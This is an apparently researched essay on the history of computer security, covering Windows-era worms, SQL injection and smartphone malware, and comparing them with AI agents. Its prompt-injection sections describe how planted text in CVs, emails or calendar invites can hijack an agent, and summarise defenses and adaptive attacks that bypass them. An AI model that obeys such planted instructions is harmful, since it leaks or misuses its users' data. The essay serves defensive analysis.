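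Reported incidents per host rose between sixfold and eightfold from 1998 to 2003, and the formula does not determine how much of that rise better reporting could explain. If people were already reporting about half of all incidents, as the formula implies with 100 attacks per incident, perfect reporting could only have doubled the rate. But if the estimate of 22,800 incidents for 1995 was right, people were reporting about 1 in 19, and better reporting could in principle account for the whole rise.

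CERT handled about 11 mail messages for every incident in 1998 and about 4 in 2003. The ratio may have fallen because people began to report smaller events, or because many reports described the same automated attack and needed little discussion. Both probably happened. Better reporting is a good reason to distrust the size of the increase in incidents, but it does not make the forecast correct, because by 2004 CERT's staff considered automated attacks so common that they saw no point in counting them.

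## Windows and the internet worms of 1999 to 2004

The most disruptive automated attacks in the last years that CERT counted incidents spread through Microsoft's software. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) lists ten of them, from Melissa in 1999 to Sasser in 2004. Some, including Melissa, were not strictly worms because they needed people to open an email attachment. Jason Healey, now a scholar at Columbia University, worked in security at an investment bank at the time. Although the bank had a strong security team, it still had to cut itself off from the internet for a week while staff installed patches when the Slammer worm struck in January 2003.

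### Any program could change any file

Windows 95 inherited much of its design from MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system for the original IBM PC of 1981. That design gave every program access to every file on the computer, including the operating system's own, so a word processor or a virus could overwrite parts of Windows. The software engineer Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025) that Microsoft could not simply close off this access because developers relied on it and thousands of programs would have stopped working.

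Microsoft had good commercial reasons to keep those programs running. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *Doing Windows, Part 10* (2022), the company had come to dominate personal computing by being the safe choice, which to customers meant that their existing software would run on the next version.

OSnews' *Windows 95 defenses against installers that overwrite a file* retells an example from Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer. Installers for other companies' products often replaced Windows system files with older versions. Microsoft tried forbidding this, but many installers then failed. So Windows 95 let installers overwrite the files, then quietly restored the newer versions. Some installers got around even that by replacing files at the next restart, before Windows could repair them, so Microsoft couldn't stop even programs with no malicious intent from damaging the system.

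When Microsoft released Windows 95, it was already selling a more secure system, Windows NT, which could restrict what each user and program was allowed to change. NT came out in 1993, although Newman describes it as Microsoft's eventual answer to the problems of Windows 95. Microsoft kept selling the less secure line, and most home users moved to the NT line only with Windows XP, after 2001.

### The rewards for shipping early

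*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, attributes this behavior to incentives created by three features of the software market. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to make, while later copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have bought programs and learned to use them find it expensive to switch. All three features favor a single dominant firm, so companies race to reach that position first.

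To win a market, a company needs other developers to write programs for its system, because customers buy the system that has the most programs. Security rules make those developers' work harder, so a company that enforces strict rules makes its product less attractive when it most needs to attract people. Windows 95 shipped with little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most programs ran with an administrator's powers and bypassed them. Once the company has won the market, users suffer most of the harm from poor security and can't easily leave. Anderson sums up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational.

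Customers did not demand better security because they could not tell which products were secure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell, so buyers find only bad cars and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on security cannot charge for it if buyers cannot see the difference.

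Customers also had little reason to protect other people. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, thought a computer owner might happily pay $100 for antivirus software but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop the machine from being used to attack Amazon.

Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the burden of proof was on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. The comparison covers only a few countries, but it tests the theory on something other than the case it was meant to explain. The theory also predicts that Microsoft's security would improve once poor security began to reduce the company's sales.

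### Code Red and Slammer

On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm that used the flaw appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses. On 19 July someone released a corrected version. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. At its peak it infected 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight Universal Time only because its author had programmed it to stop then and prepare to flood the White House website with traffic.

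The worm mainly hit homes and small businesses, although most of the news coverage was about large corporations. In each time zone, the number of active infected computers rose at about 8 a.m. and fell as people went home. Companies don't switch off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of these machines were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The researchers also found that Microsoft owned the networks with the most infected machines.

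They also checked how quickly people installed the patch. Every day from 24 July, they picked 10,000 of the infected computers at random and tested whether each was still vulnerable. News outlets were warning that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August, yet the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. The patched share was 32% when the worm returned and infected about 275,000 computers, and it then doubled to 64%. By 14 August the share had reached 66% in Britain and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

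Slammer struck on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses and thought the true number was higher (*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm was attacking at full strength within about three minutes and had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten.

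Going from 1 infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings (2^16.2 ≈ 75,000), or 138 seconds at 8.5 seconds per doubling. The table shows the same calculation for Code Red. Its last three rows are calculated as if growth never slowed.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch available for | 23 days | about 6 months |
| Computers infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Reported doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
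| Doublings from one computer | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Time for all the doublings | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| Time left after the first 1,000 infections | 5.2 hours | 53 seconds |

An administrator who noticed Code Red when it reached its thousandth machine would have had most of a working day left to phone colleagues and disconnect networks, roughly as administrators did in 1988. With Slammer, the same administrator would have had less than a minute. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion, but nearly all the infections had already happened.

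In reality growth does slow down, because copies waste more and more of their attempts on machines that already have the worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red with an equation that also describes epidemics:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and K is the number of machines each copy can infect per unit of time at the start. While a is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69 ÷ K (0.69 is the natural log of 2). Slammer's K was about 7 a minute, which gives a doubling time of 6 seconds instead of the reported 8.5. The published doubling times for both worms appear to be 1 ÷ K, which is about 44% too long. If so, defenders had less time than the table shows.

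Slammer caused trouble by clogging networks with its own traffic, though it contained no instructions to do damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions canceled flights, failures at some of Bank of America's cash machines, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington. It also points out that a quieter worm could have stopped after ten minutes and left its author a way into 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would ever have identified.

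### One flaw in many machines

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) blamed the worms on monoculture, the wide use of the same software, which lets one flaw expose many systems at once. By one estimate, Windows had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. They argued that worms spread so fast because the next machine very likely ran the same software. Backup computers protect well against random breakdowns but poorly against a shared flaw, since a hospital with two identical servers can lose both at once. They compared the remedy, a wider mix of software, to a farmer planting more than one crop.

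Many machines stayed unpatched because users and operators fell behind on Microsoft's patches. Microsoft was issuing a critical patch about every six days, and some patches created new faults. Ordinary users didn't understand the patches, and operators of essential systems could not risk installing one before they had tested it.

The experts proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the machines in government or in any critical industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, published their report. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* quoted a critic who called it "a bit one-sided" and suggested that working with the association had hurt the experts' independence. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him.

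Their reasoning about shared flaws is sound, but Slammer is a weak example of it. They wrote that Nimda, a worm of September 2001, and Slammer had attacked "millions" of Windows computers. Measurements showed that Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, or 1 in 2,300 of the hosts on the internet that month. A worm that fast could spread through a product with far less than 94% of the market. Moore and colleagues calculated that it could have infected a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

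This weakens the case for the 50% cap. If half of Slammer's victims had been running a different company's database, each random attempt would have been half as likely to find a victim, so the doubling time would have risen to 17 seconds. The worm would have needed 15.2 doublings to reach the other half, which would have taken 4.3 minutes instead of 2.3. The cap would have halved the number of victims but given defenders only two more minutes, too little time to respond. The cap is more useful for limiting severity, and it was proposed mainly so that enough computers would survive for society to keep functioning.

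### How the forecasts turned out

In August 2002 Staniford, Paxson and Weaver predicted worms that could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour. Slammer did so five months later. All three helped to write the Slammer studies, so they were partly assessing their own forecast, but Bradner (2003), an outside columnist, thought Slammer had shown it to be too conservative.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" was less accurate about how a worm would become so fast. It mostly attributed such speed to careful preparation by the worm's author. Slammer chose addresses at random, as Code Red had, but was faster because it did not wait for replies. The paper's model was also inaccurate for Code Red's return in August 2001. The worm's slower growth implied that more than half of the vulnerable systems had been fixed, but a direct survey found that only about a third had.

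The forecast of how fast a worm could spread was correct because it depended only on things the researchers could measure, such as the number of vulnerable machines and the speed of their connections, and on one person being willing to release such a worm.

Forecasts of damage did worse. Weaver and Paxson estimated that the worst plausible worm attack on Windows computers in the United States would cause $50 billion in damage (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). According to Bradner (2004), such a worm might infect 50 million machines, but the estimate put the damage to home PCs at zero, and Staniford thought the true cost could be "substantially larger". In October 2004, the same researchers, with David Moore, calculated that a worm could reach 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds, according to the abstract quoted by Granneman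 in *The math behind Flash Worms*.

Neither worm has appeared in that form. The closest cases came 13 years later, in 2017, when WannaCry and NotPetya locked or destroyed data on computers around the world. Both used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and both infected far fewer than 50 million machines.

The 22 years since 2004 without a worst-case worm are evidence about how likely one is, though they do not rule one out. If the chance of such a worm had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been 0.9^22, or about 10%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 80%. The record is therefore decent evidence against an annual chance of 10% and almost no evidence against one of 1%. Even at 1% a year, a $50 billion worm would have an expected cost of $500 million a year.

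### Why the worms became rare

In a memo called "Trustworthy computing", sent on 15 January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Register printed the memo and suspected a public relations exercise, noting that Microsoft had endured years of embarrassment before it made one simple safety change to its email program. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by its progress.

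Microsoft stopped work to retrain its programmers. A slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* gives the number as 7,000 for February, while a book that Healey quotes gives 8,500 employees and two months. The results took longer, and Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all came after Gates's January 2002 memo, because better-trained programmers could do little for the software customers were already running.

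Microsoft made a more direct change for those customers in August 2004, when it released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. The update turned on a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from outside, and pressed users to accept automatic updates. The office workers in the Code Red study did not know that they were running a web server, so they would not have looked for a patch. A firewall that is on by default can protect such people without any decision on their part, even if their machines still have the flaw.

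The timing fits Anderson's theory. By 2002 Microsoft had won its market, and poor security had become a threat to sales. The memo, quoted in Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*, warned that without better security customers would be unwilling or unable to use the company's other work. Geer and colleagues noticed that Microsoft had begun to delay products for security reasons and took this as further proof of monopoly, since a company with serious rivals could not have waited. If they were right, the dominance that spread each flaw so widely also helped pay for the repair, and it let one company change the default settings on most of the world's PCs.

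Attackers' motives also changed. Healey dates the "rise of the professionals" to the mid-2000s, when criminals and intelligence agencies began to break into computers on a much larger scale. Many earlier worm authors had wanted attention, but criminals who steal card numbers or rent out botnets (groups of compromised computers controlled together) prefer to go unnoticed.

It is hard to know how much each change contributed to the improvement. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers even though Microsoft had released a patch the month before. Its controllers did little harm with those computers. Mass infection was evidently still possible four years after the firewall update, so the calm was partly due to what attackers wanted. Their aims could change without any failure by Microsoft, and they did in 2017 with WannaCry and NotPetya, which the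 US government blamed on North Korea and Russia respectively.

The worm era supports a limited version of the claim that institutions learn in time. Microsoft reformed, and its reforms helped. But the most useful default settings arrived five years after Melissa, and until then the damage depended heavily on the restraint of worm writers.

### The comparison with Windows 95

Newman's essay in Second Thoughts applies the history of Windows 95 to AI agents. Windows 95 and agents are both useful because they can do almost anything on a user's behalf, and an attacker who takes control of them gains the same freedom. With agents, the attacker may need only to place text where the agent will read it. When Newman wrote in 2025, nearly all known attacks of this kind were demonstrations by researchers. Newman did not find this reassuring, because viruses became a serious problem only after personal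 computers had been on sale for 10 to 15 years. Newman expected a shorter delay for agents.

The essay also notes that in 1995 computer scientists already understood how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's task was to move its customers to one. Nobody knows how to design a secure AI agent, even in principle, which makes the comparison less comforting. According to Newman, existing techniques either restrict what an agent can do or make attacks harder without ruling them out.

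Windows NT offered a sound design from 1993, but the move to it still took about a decade, which is a strong objection to citing Windows as proof that agents will become secure in time. The design was also less of a cure than the essay implies. Code Red attacked web servers in the Windows NT family, and Blaster and Sasser spread among Windows 2000 and XP machines, also in that family. Keeping programs apart limits the damage that one hijacked program can do to the rest of the computer, but it does not remove flaws from programs that accept connections from strangers. Even if researchers find an equivalent of Windows NT for agents, the record suggests that serious incidents would continue for years.

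### Whether the worm era could return

Healey bases a forecast on the same history. The worms succeeded through unpatched flaws and needed hardly any deception. Later intruders relied more on deception, partly because easy flaws had become scarcer. Healey expects AI to reverse this shift in the near term by finding flaws much faster than organizations can patch them. Healey is more optimistic about the long term, when people would have found and fixed the flaws in old software. Until then, AI-based defenses would mostly protect rich organizations and the customers of large AI companies, leaving out many hospital devices, factory controls and home routers.

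Healey gives three reasons for the end of the worm era, and AI directly undoes only the first, the drop in easy flaws. The second, layered defenses, still helps the organizations that have them. The third, the shift to professional attackers, no longer offers much protection. Ransomware gangs make money from disruption, so they have less need to stay quiet, and Healey compares their rapid attacks on many targets to those of the worm authors.

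Anderson's 2001 paper contains a calculation that helps to show why things might get worse before they get better. Suppose that a large program has a million bugs, and that each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably still there. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, apparently by a slip. The corrected figures make the argument stronger.)

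Now suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing by the same factor and the defender fixes every bug as soon as it turns up.

| Testing, compared with Anderson's example | Bugs the attacker finds | Share of all bugs the defender finds | Attacker's bugs still unfixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 times | 1 | 1% | about 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | more than 99.99% | fewer than 1 |

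The attacker gains at first because the defender hasn't found most of the additional bugs yet. Later the defender runs out of bugs to find, leaving the attacker with almost none. This matches Healey's forest fire, including the recovery.

However, the recovery depends on the assumption about fixing. A defender who finds a bug can write a patch, but other people have to install it. Five weeks after Microsoft released the patch for Code Red, 68% of the surveyed computers still didn't have it, even though the worm had already infected all of them. With patching that slow, each of the attacker's 1,000 bugs would still work on about two thirds of the machines.

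## SQL injection on the web and prompt injection in AI agents

SQL injection was a flaw in code that many programmers had written for their own websites, so each of them had to find and repair it separately, whereas Microsoft could send every Windows user the same patch. Security specialists often compare it with prompt injection, a way of hijacking AI agents. SQL injection has a simple and complete fix, so its history shows how long people can take to adopt a solution they already have.

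Most websites store information in a database and retrieve it with commands written in SQL (Structured Query Language). Suppose a shop lets visitors look up an order by surname. The programmer writes the beginning of a command, roughly "find the orders of the customer named", and the site adds whatever the visitor types. SQL uses punctuation to mark where a name ends. A visitor who types that punctuation and then some SQL has written part of the command, and the database runs it. This may let the attacker read, change or delete every customer's records.

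The fix is a parameterized query. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, which determines what the command will do, and then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. If the text contains SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name instead of running it. Some programmers instead try to strip dangerous characters from the text, a method that CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) calls brittle and easy to bypass.

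### How long the repair took to spread

Jeff Forristal, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy, wrote the first public discussion of SQL injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). It appeared in the online magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998. MySQL, a free database behind many websites, added parameterized queries, which fix the flaw, in 2004. Java programmers had had an equivalent since 1997, the year before Forristal's article.

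SQL injection still grew from 0.4% of reported vulnerabilities in 2001 to 5.6% in 2004 and 13.6% in 2006, according to *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (Christey and Martin, 2007). CVE, the main public list of vulnerabilities, leaves out flaws in code written for a single website. The share also rose partly because beginners could easily find SQL injection flaws in amateur software.

In *Quo Vadis?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda expected reports of SQL injection to decline as developers learned how to prevent it, but there were about as many in 2009 as in 2006. They tested whether subtle flaws had replaced the easy ones and found that most attacks were still very simple. The reports had shifted toward obscure software, though, and 89% of the 3,021 affected applications had no Wikipedia article. Makers of well-known products seem to have learned from the mistake, while newcomers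 kept repeating it.

Criminals were also slow to exploit SQL injection. In eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (December 2009), an IBM researcher said that criminals had worked out how to use it broadly only in the previous year or so. One wave of automated attacks reportedly compromised more than half a million websites, according to the Pwnie Awards, which recognize security research and failures. Anyone who had judged the danger by the first nine years of attacks would have badly underestimated it.

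US prosecutors said in 2009 that the hacker Albert Gonzalez and two accomplices had used SQL injection to steal more than 130 million card numbers from the payment processor Heartland and other companies. In 2015 attackers used it to steal the details of about 157,000 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, through old web pages. TalkTalk had acquired the pages with another business and did not know they were vulnerable.

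The best-known measure of the flaw's decline is the Top 10 list of web application risks from OWASP, a nonprofit security organization. *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken, charts the rank of "injection", a category that covers SQL injection and similar flaws. Injection ranked sixth in 2004, second in 2007, and first in 2010, 2013 and 2017.

| Year | Event | Years since first description |
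| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | Phrack describes SQL injection | 0 |
| 2004 | MySQL adds parameterized queries | 6 |
| 2010 | Injection reaches first place in the OWASP list | 12 |
| 2021 | Injection falls to third | 23 |
| 2025 | Injection falls to fifth | 27 |

By this measure, the flaw began to decline between 13 and 17 years after MySQL offered the fix. The drop in 2021 is more impressive than it looks because OWASP widened the category that year to include cross-site scripting (heise online, *Awareness for Web Security*), in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people view. But a rank can also fall because other problems get worse, and two other categories overtook injection in 2025.

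A ranking by MITRE, a research organization, points the other way. SQL injection is second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. Reports of SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), although changes in how people classify vulnerabilities contributed to such increases. MITRE counts total reports, while OWASP measures a rate, the share of tested applications that have a flaw. The total also depends on who is searching. One company specializing in add-ons for the website software WordPress accounted for 7,007 of the 48,185 vulnerabilities published in 2025, according to The Stack, a technology news site. OWASP's measure is better for judging the risk to a typical website.

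Even a rare flaw can do great damage. In 2023 the criminal gang Cl0p used SQL injection against MOVEit, a program that organizations use to transfer files. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organizations and almost 95 million affected people (Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024)). The attacks came 25 years after the first description of SQL injection and led to the alert from CISA and the FBI, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024).

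The repair spread slowly, partly because programmers had to apply it in many places. If a site passes visitors' text to its database in 500 places and its programmers handle 99% of them correctly, five are still vulnerable, and an attacker needs only one. Better defaults helped more than warnings did. When the standard tools for building websites use parameterized queries automatically, even a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection will usually write code that is safe from it.

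### One channel for commands and data

In a prompt injection attack, an AI model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. The term dates from 2022. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, for example, one applicant's CV might contain hidden text telling the model to approve it. At a 2025 security conference, researchers demonstrated 14 such attacks on assistants that used Google's Gemini model. Second Thoughts says that a document, email or calendar invitation could be enough to make an assistant leak a user's messages or turn on the heating. Attackers have since used the method in real incidents.

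Prompt injection has much the same cause as SQL injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts its reply one token at a time. Developers can label part of the sequence as data, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat it as data. Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), compares this confusion between data and instructions to a story about an actor who slips a promise of marriage into a colleague's script. The colleague says the line on stage, and the question is whether the promise is binding.

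The resemblance between SQL injection and prompt injection can mislead people, writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). David C had noticed that many web security specialists assumed the two problems were alike, and worried that they would expect a similar fix. Programmers can enforce the boundary between commands and data in a database because it handles the two differently, but a language model has no such boundary, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

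David C prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can do when that happens.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, drew a similar comparison with the telephone network. In the 1960s, the tones that controlled AT&T's switches traveled on the same line as the caller's voice. A tone of 2,600 hertz gave free calls from a pay phone, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce it. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but new tricks kept working until the 1980s, when a system called SS7 moved the control signals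 to a separate channel. Whistling into the phone then did nothing. (The network still wasn't secure. In 2017, criminals with access to SS7 itself intercepted text messages in order to rob German bank customers.)

Telephone engineers could separate voice from control signals because a caller's voice didn't need to operate the switch. Schneier doubts that anyone can separate data from instructions in the same way for today's language models, because people want the data to affect what the model does. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program by following its manual wants the agent to act on the manual's instructions. The same sentence could be a legitimate step in one document and an attack in another, and often only the user's intention distinguishes the two.

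This is a problem for the blog post *Agentic AI Security*, which likens language models to early PC processors that kept code and data in the same memory without protection. The post treats today's filters, like early virus scanners, as a stage before proper architectural fixes. The comparison describes the filters well, but chip designers could specify exactly what the hardware should forbid, and nobody has managed that for an agent that takes instructions from documents. Schneier expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate instructions from data, but this is a hope about future research that the history of SQL does not support.

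### Restricting the agent

Developers can already apply part of the fix for SQL injection to agents by restricting what an agent may do after it reads untrusted text. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads something from another person, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarize it but not search its owner's files. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach by describing prompt injection as only the first step of a longer attack, which gives defenders later chances to stop it.

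Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built a stricter design called CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only supply values that the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can block the program from sending a private file to an address that a stranger supplied. Like a parameterized query, the program is fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

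On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Many companies would accept losing about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent could do. The loss is probably larger for open-ended work, because nobody can write the plan for a reasonable request like "Do whatever my accountant's email asks" without reading the email. CaMeL also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false information, such as the wrong time for a meeting.

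Other defenses train the model to ignore planted instructions or use a filter to catch them. They reduce the agent's usefulness less but give no guarantee. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to stop almost every attack, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Tests with a fixed list of attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a defense will hold up against an attacker who can keep trying.

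Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.5 model (November 2025) shows that prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can keep trying, whereas a parameterized query blocks SQL injection however many times it is attempted. In one set of tests, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6% of cases with 10 attempts and in 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% (1 − 0.953^100). So some targets were much harder to attack than the average suggests, but more than half were still compromised within 100 attempts.

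A commenter on Schneier's essay objected that people can trick human assistants too, and employers still trust them. Schneier answered that we have had millennia to learn what kinds of mistakes people make, while AI assistants are new and still changing. The objection is right that an agent can be worth using without being perfectly secure, but the acceptable failure rate depends on how many attacks the agent faces. Sending a million malicious emails costs very little, and if 1% of them succeeded, they would cause 10,000 hijackings.

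### What the developers promised

In 2025, none of the main developers promised a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time in one test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Meta proposed in October that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

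Second Thoughts quotes an interview in which Google's Andy Wen called real attacks "exceedingly rare" and hoped that everyday users would not have to worry much. The essay also quotes Anthropic's advice to watch Claude while using a new feature and to stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. That advice is sensible for an experiment, but people use agents largely so that they don't have to watch each step.

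### How far the precedent goes

The slow adoption of parameterized queries is a reason to expect that restrictions on agents will also spread slowly. They may spread even more slowly, because a parameterized query takes a programmer almost no extra work, whereas a restricted agent does less for its user. A company that restricts its agent while competitors don't may lose customers, much as Anderson argued about operating systems. However, a few companies supply the models behind many agents, so better training can reach thousands of applications without each developer rewriting anything.

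The history of SQL injection is no guide to how far the incident rate for agents will fall. Websites that used parameterized queries everywhere were safe from SQL injection, so the remaining break-ins happened where someone had not used them. An attacker can still hijack an agent whose developer has followed all the current advice, and can do harm with it unless the developer has also removed the powers the attacker would need. David C accepts that a language model may therefore be the wrong tool for jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

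## Smartphones, where the predicted malware epidemic stayed small

Phone makers restricted apps before attackers had done much damage, and most customers accepted the restrictions. Many security specialists had expected phones to repeat the history of PC viruses. Phones mostly didn't, so smartphones are the best test of the idea that every new computing technology goes through a malware epidemic.

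In June 2004 antivirus companies described Cabir, a worm that copied itself between phones over Bluetooth. It did little except run down batteries. Within two years there were more than 200 phone viruses, and their number was growing about as fast as the number of PC viruses had after the first one appeared in 1986.

### Who predicted an epidemic

In January 2005, *Dial 'V' for Virus* (Simonds, 2005) told small businesses that experts agreed it was "only a matter of time" before viruses inundated phones. That December, the antivirus company McAfee said 2006 could be a turning point and expected smartphone users to suffer much more damage than PC users, according to *Security experts predict mobile malware* (Techworld, 2005). Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the Finnish security firm F-Secure, wrote in *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006) that for phones "the time is now 1988" and that there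 was only a brief window to act. He thought phone malware could become a worse problem than PC malware. McAfee and F-Secure both sold antivirus software for phones, so their predictions warrant some suspicion.

Academics also worried about phone malware. *On Cellular Botnets* (Traynor, Lin and colleagues, 2009) called phones "largely insecure" and studied what a botnet of them could do to a cellular network. Four years later, Traynor co-wrote the study that found almost no infected phones.

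The research firm Gartner was more skeptical. In June 2005 it listed widespread damage from mobile malware among the five most over-hyped threats, as The Register's *Gartner lambasts security FUDmongers* (2005) reported. But Gartner also wanted every wireless carrier to offer protection by the end of 2006, according to Government Technology, and it expected no serious phone virus before the end of 2007 because too few phones could carry one. That reasoning implies that serious viruses would appear once smartphones became common, so Gartner's forecast was right partly for the wrong reason.

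Hypponen's own forecast is hard to judge because it was conditional. In the spring of 2006, he said that phones would probably never get as bad as PCs, because phone companies were already working on viruses, whereas neither Microsoft nor the hardware makers had done anything about them in 1988. ZDNet Australia's *First mobile phone virus nears 2nd birthday* quotes his hope that, if the industry handled the problem well, there would not be 165,000 phone viruses in 2020. By count, this was far too optimistic, since Google found 27 million new malicious apps outside its store in 2025 alone. That count does not measure the share of phones infected.

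### How many phones had malware

Hypponen's 2007 slides mention an operator with 14 million customers and over 8,000 infected devices, or about 0.06%. *The Core of the Matter* (Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) was the first large independent measurement. Before an app can contact a server by name, the phone has to look up the server's address. The study searched a major US carrier's records of these lookups from 21 days in 2012 for names that phone malware was known to use. It found 3,492 infected devices among 380.5 million, or about 0.0009%.

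The figure of 380 million phones, more than any US carrier had, is a sum of daily totals of about 18 million, because the researchers could not recognize a phone from one day to the next. On an average day, about 166 phones contacted one of the malicious names. If these were the same phones every day, 0.0009% is the right rate for the whole period. If they were different phones each day, up to 3,492 of roughly 18 million had malware, or about 0.02%.

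For *The Company You Keep* (2013), Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues modified Carat, a battery-saving app, to report which apps were running on 55,278 Android devices between March and October 2013. They looked for exact matches with lists of known malware. One list matched apps on 154 devices (0.28%) and another on 144 (0.26%), but only 13 devices had matches on both lists. The lists differed partly because they used different definitions of malware. One of the most common matches was a tool that many people install deliberately to get full control of their own phones.

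These rates are about 300 times the rate in the carrier's records. Truong and colleagues point out that malware which only sends expensive text messages may never look up a server, and that infection was reportedly more common in China and Russia than in the United States. They could place at least 13 of their infected devices in the United States. If 36% of all the devices studied were in North America, as Carat's users were overall, then at least 0.07% of the North American devices were infected. That could be as little as three or four times the carrier study's upper figure of 0.02%. Infected devices may also have been overrepresented among Carat's users, because devices with malware from one of the lists ran out of battery sooner, which gave their owners an extra reason to install a battery-saving app.

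*Uncovering the Footprints of Malicious Traffic in Cellular Data Networks* (Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah, 2015) used security alerts from another set of US carrier data and counted adware and leaks of a phone's location as well as more serious malware. Google's own figures come from Play Protect, which scans Android devices for harmful apps. Google (2018) reported that fewer than 1% of devices had a harmful app in 2014, and *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (Google, 2019) gives 0.45% for 2018.

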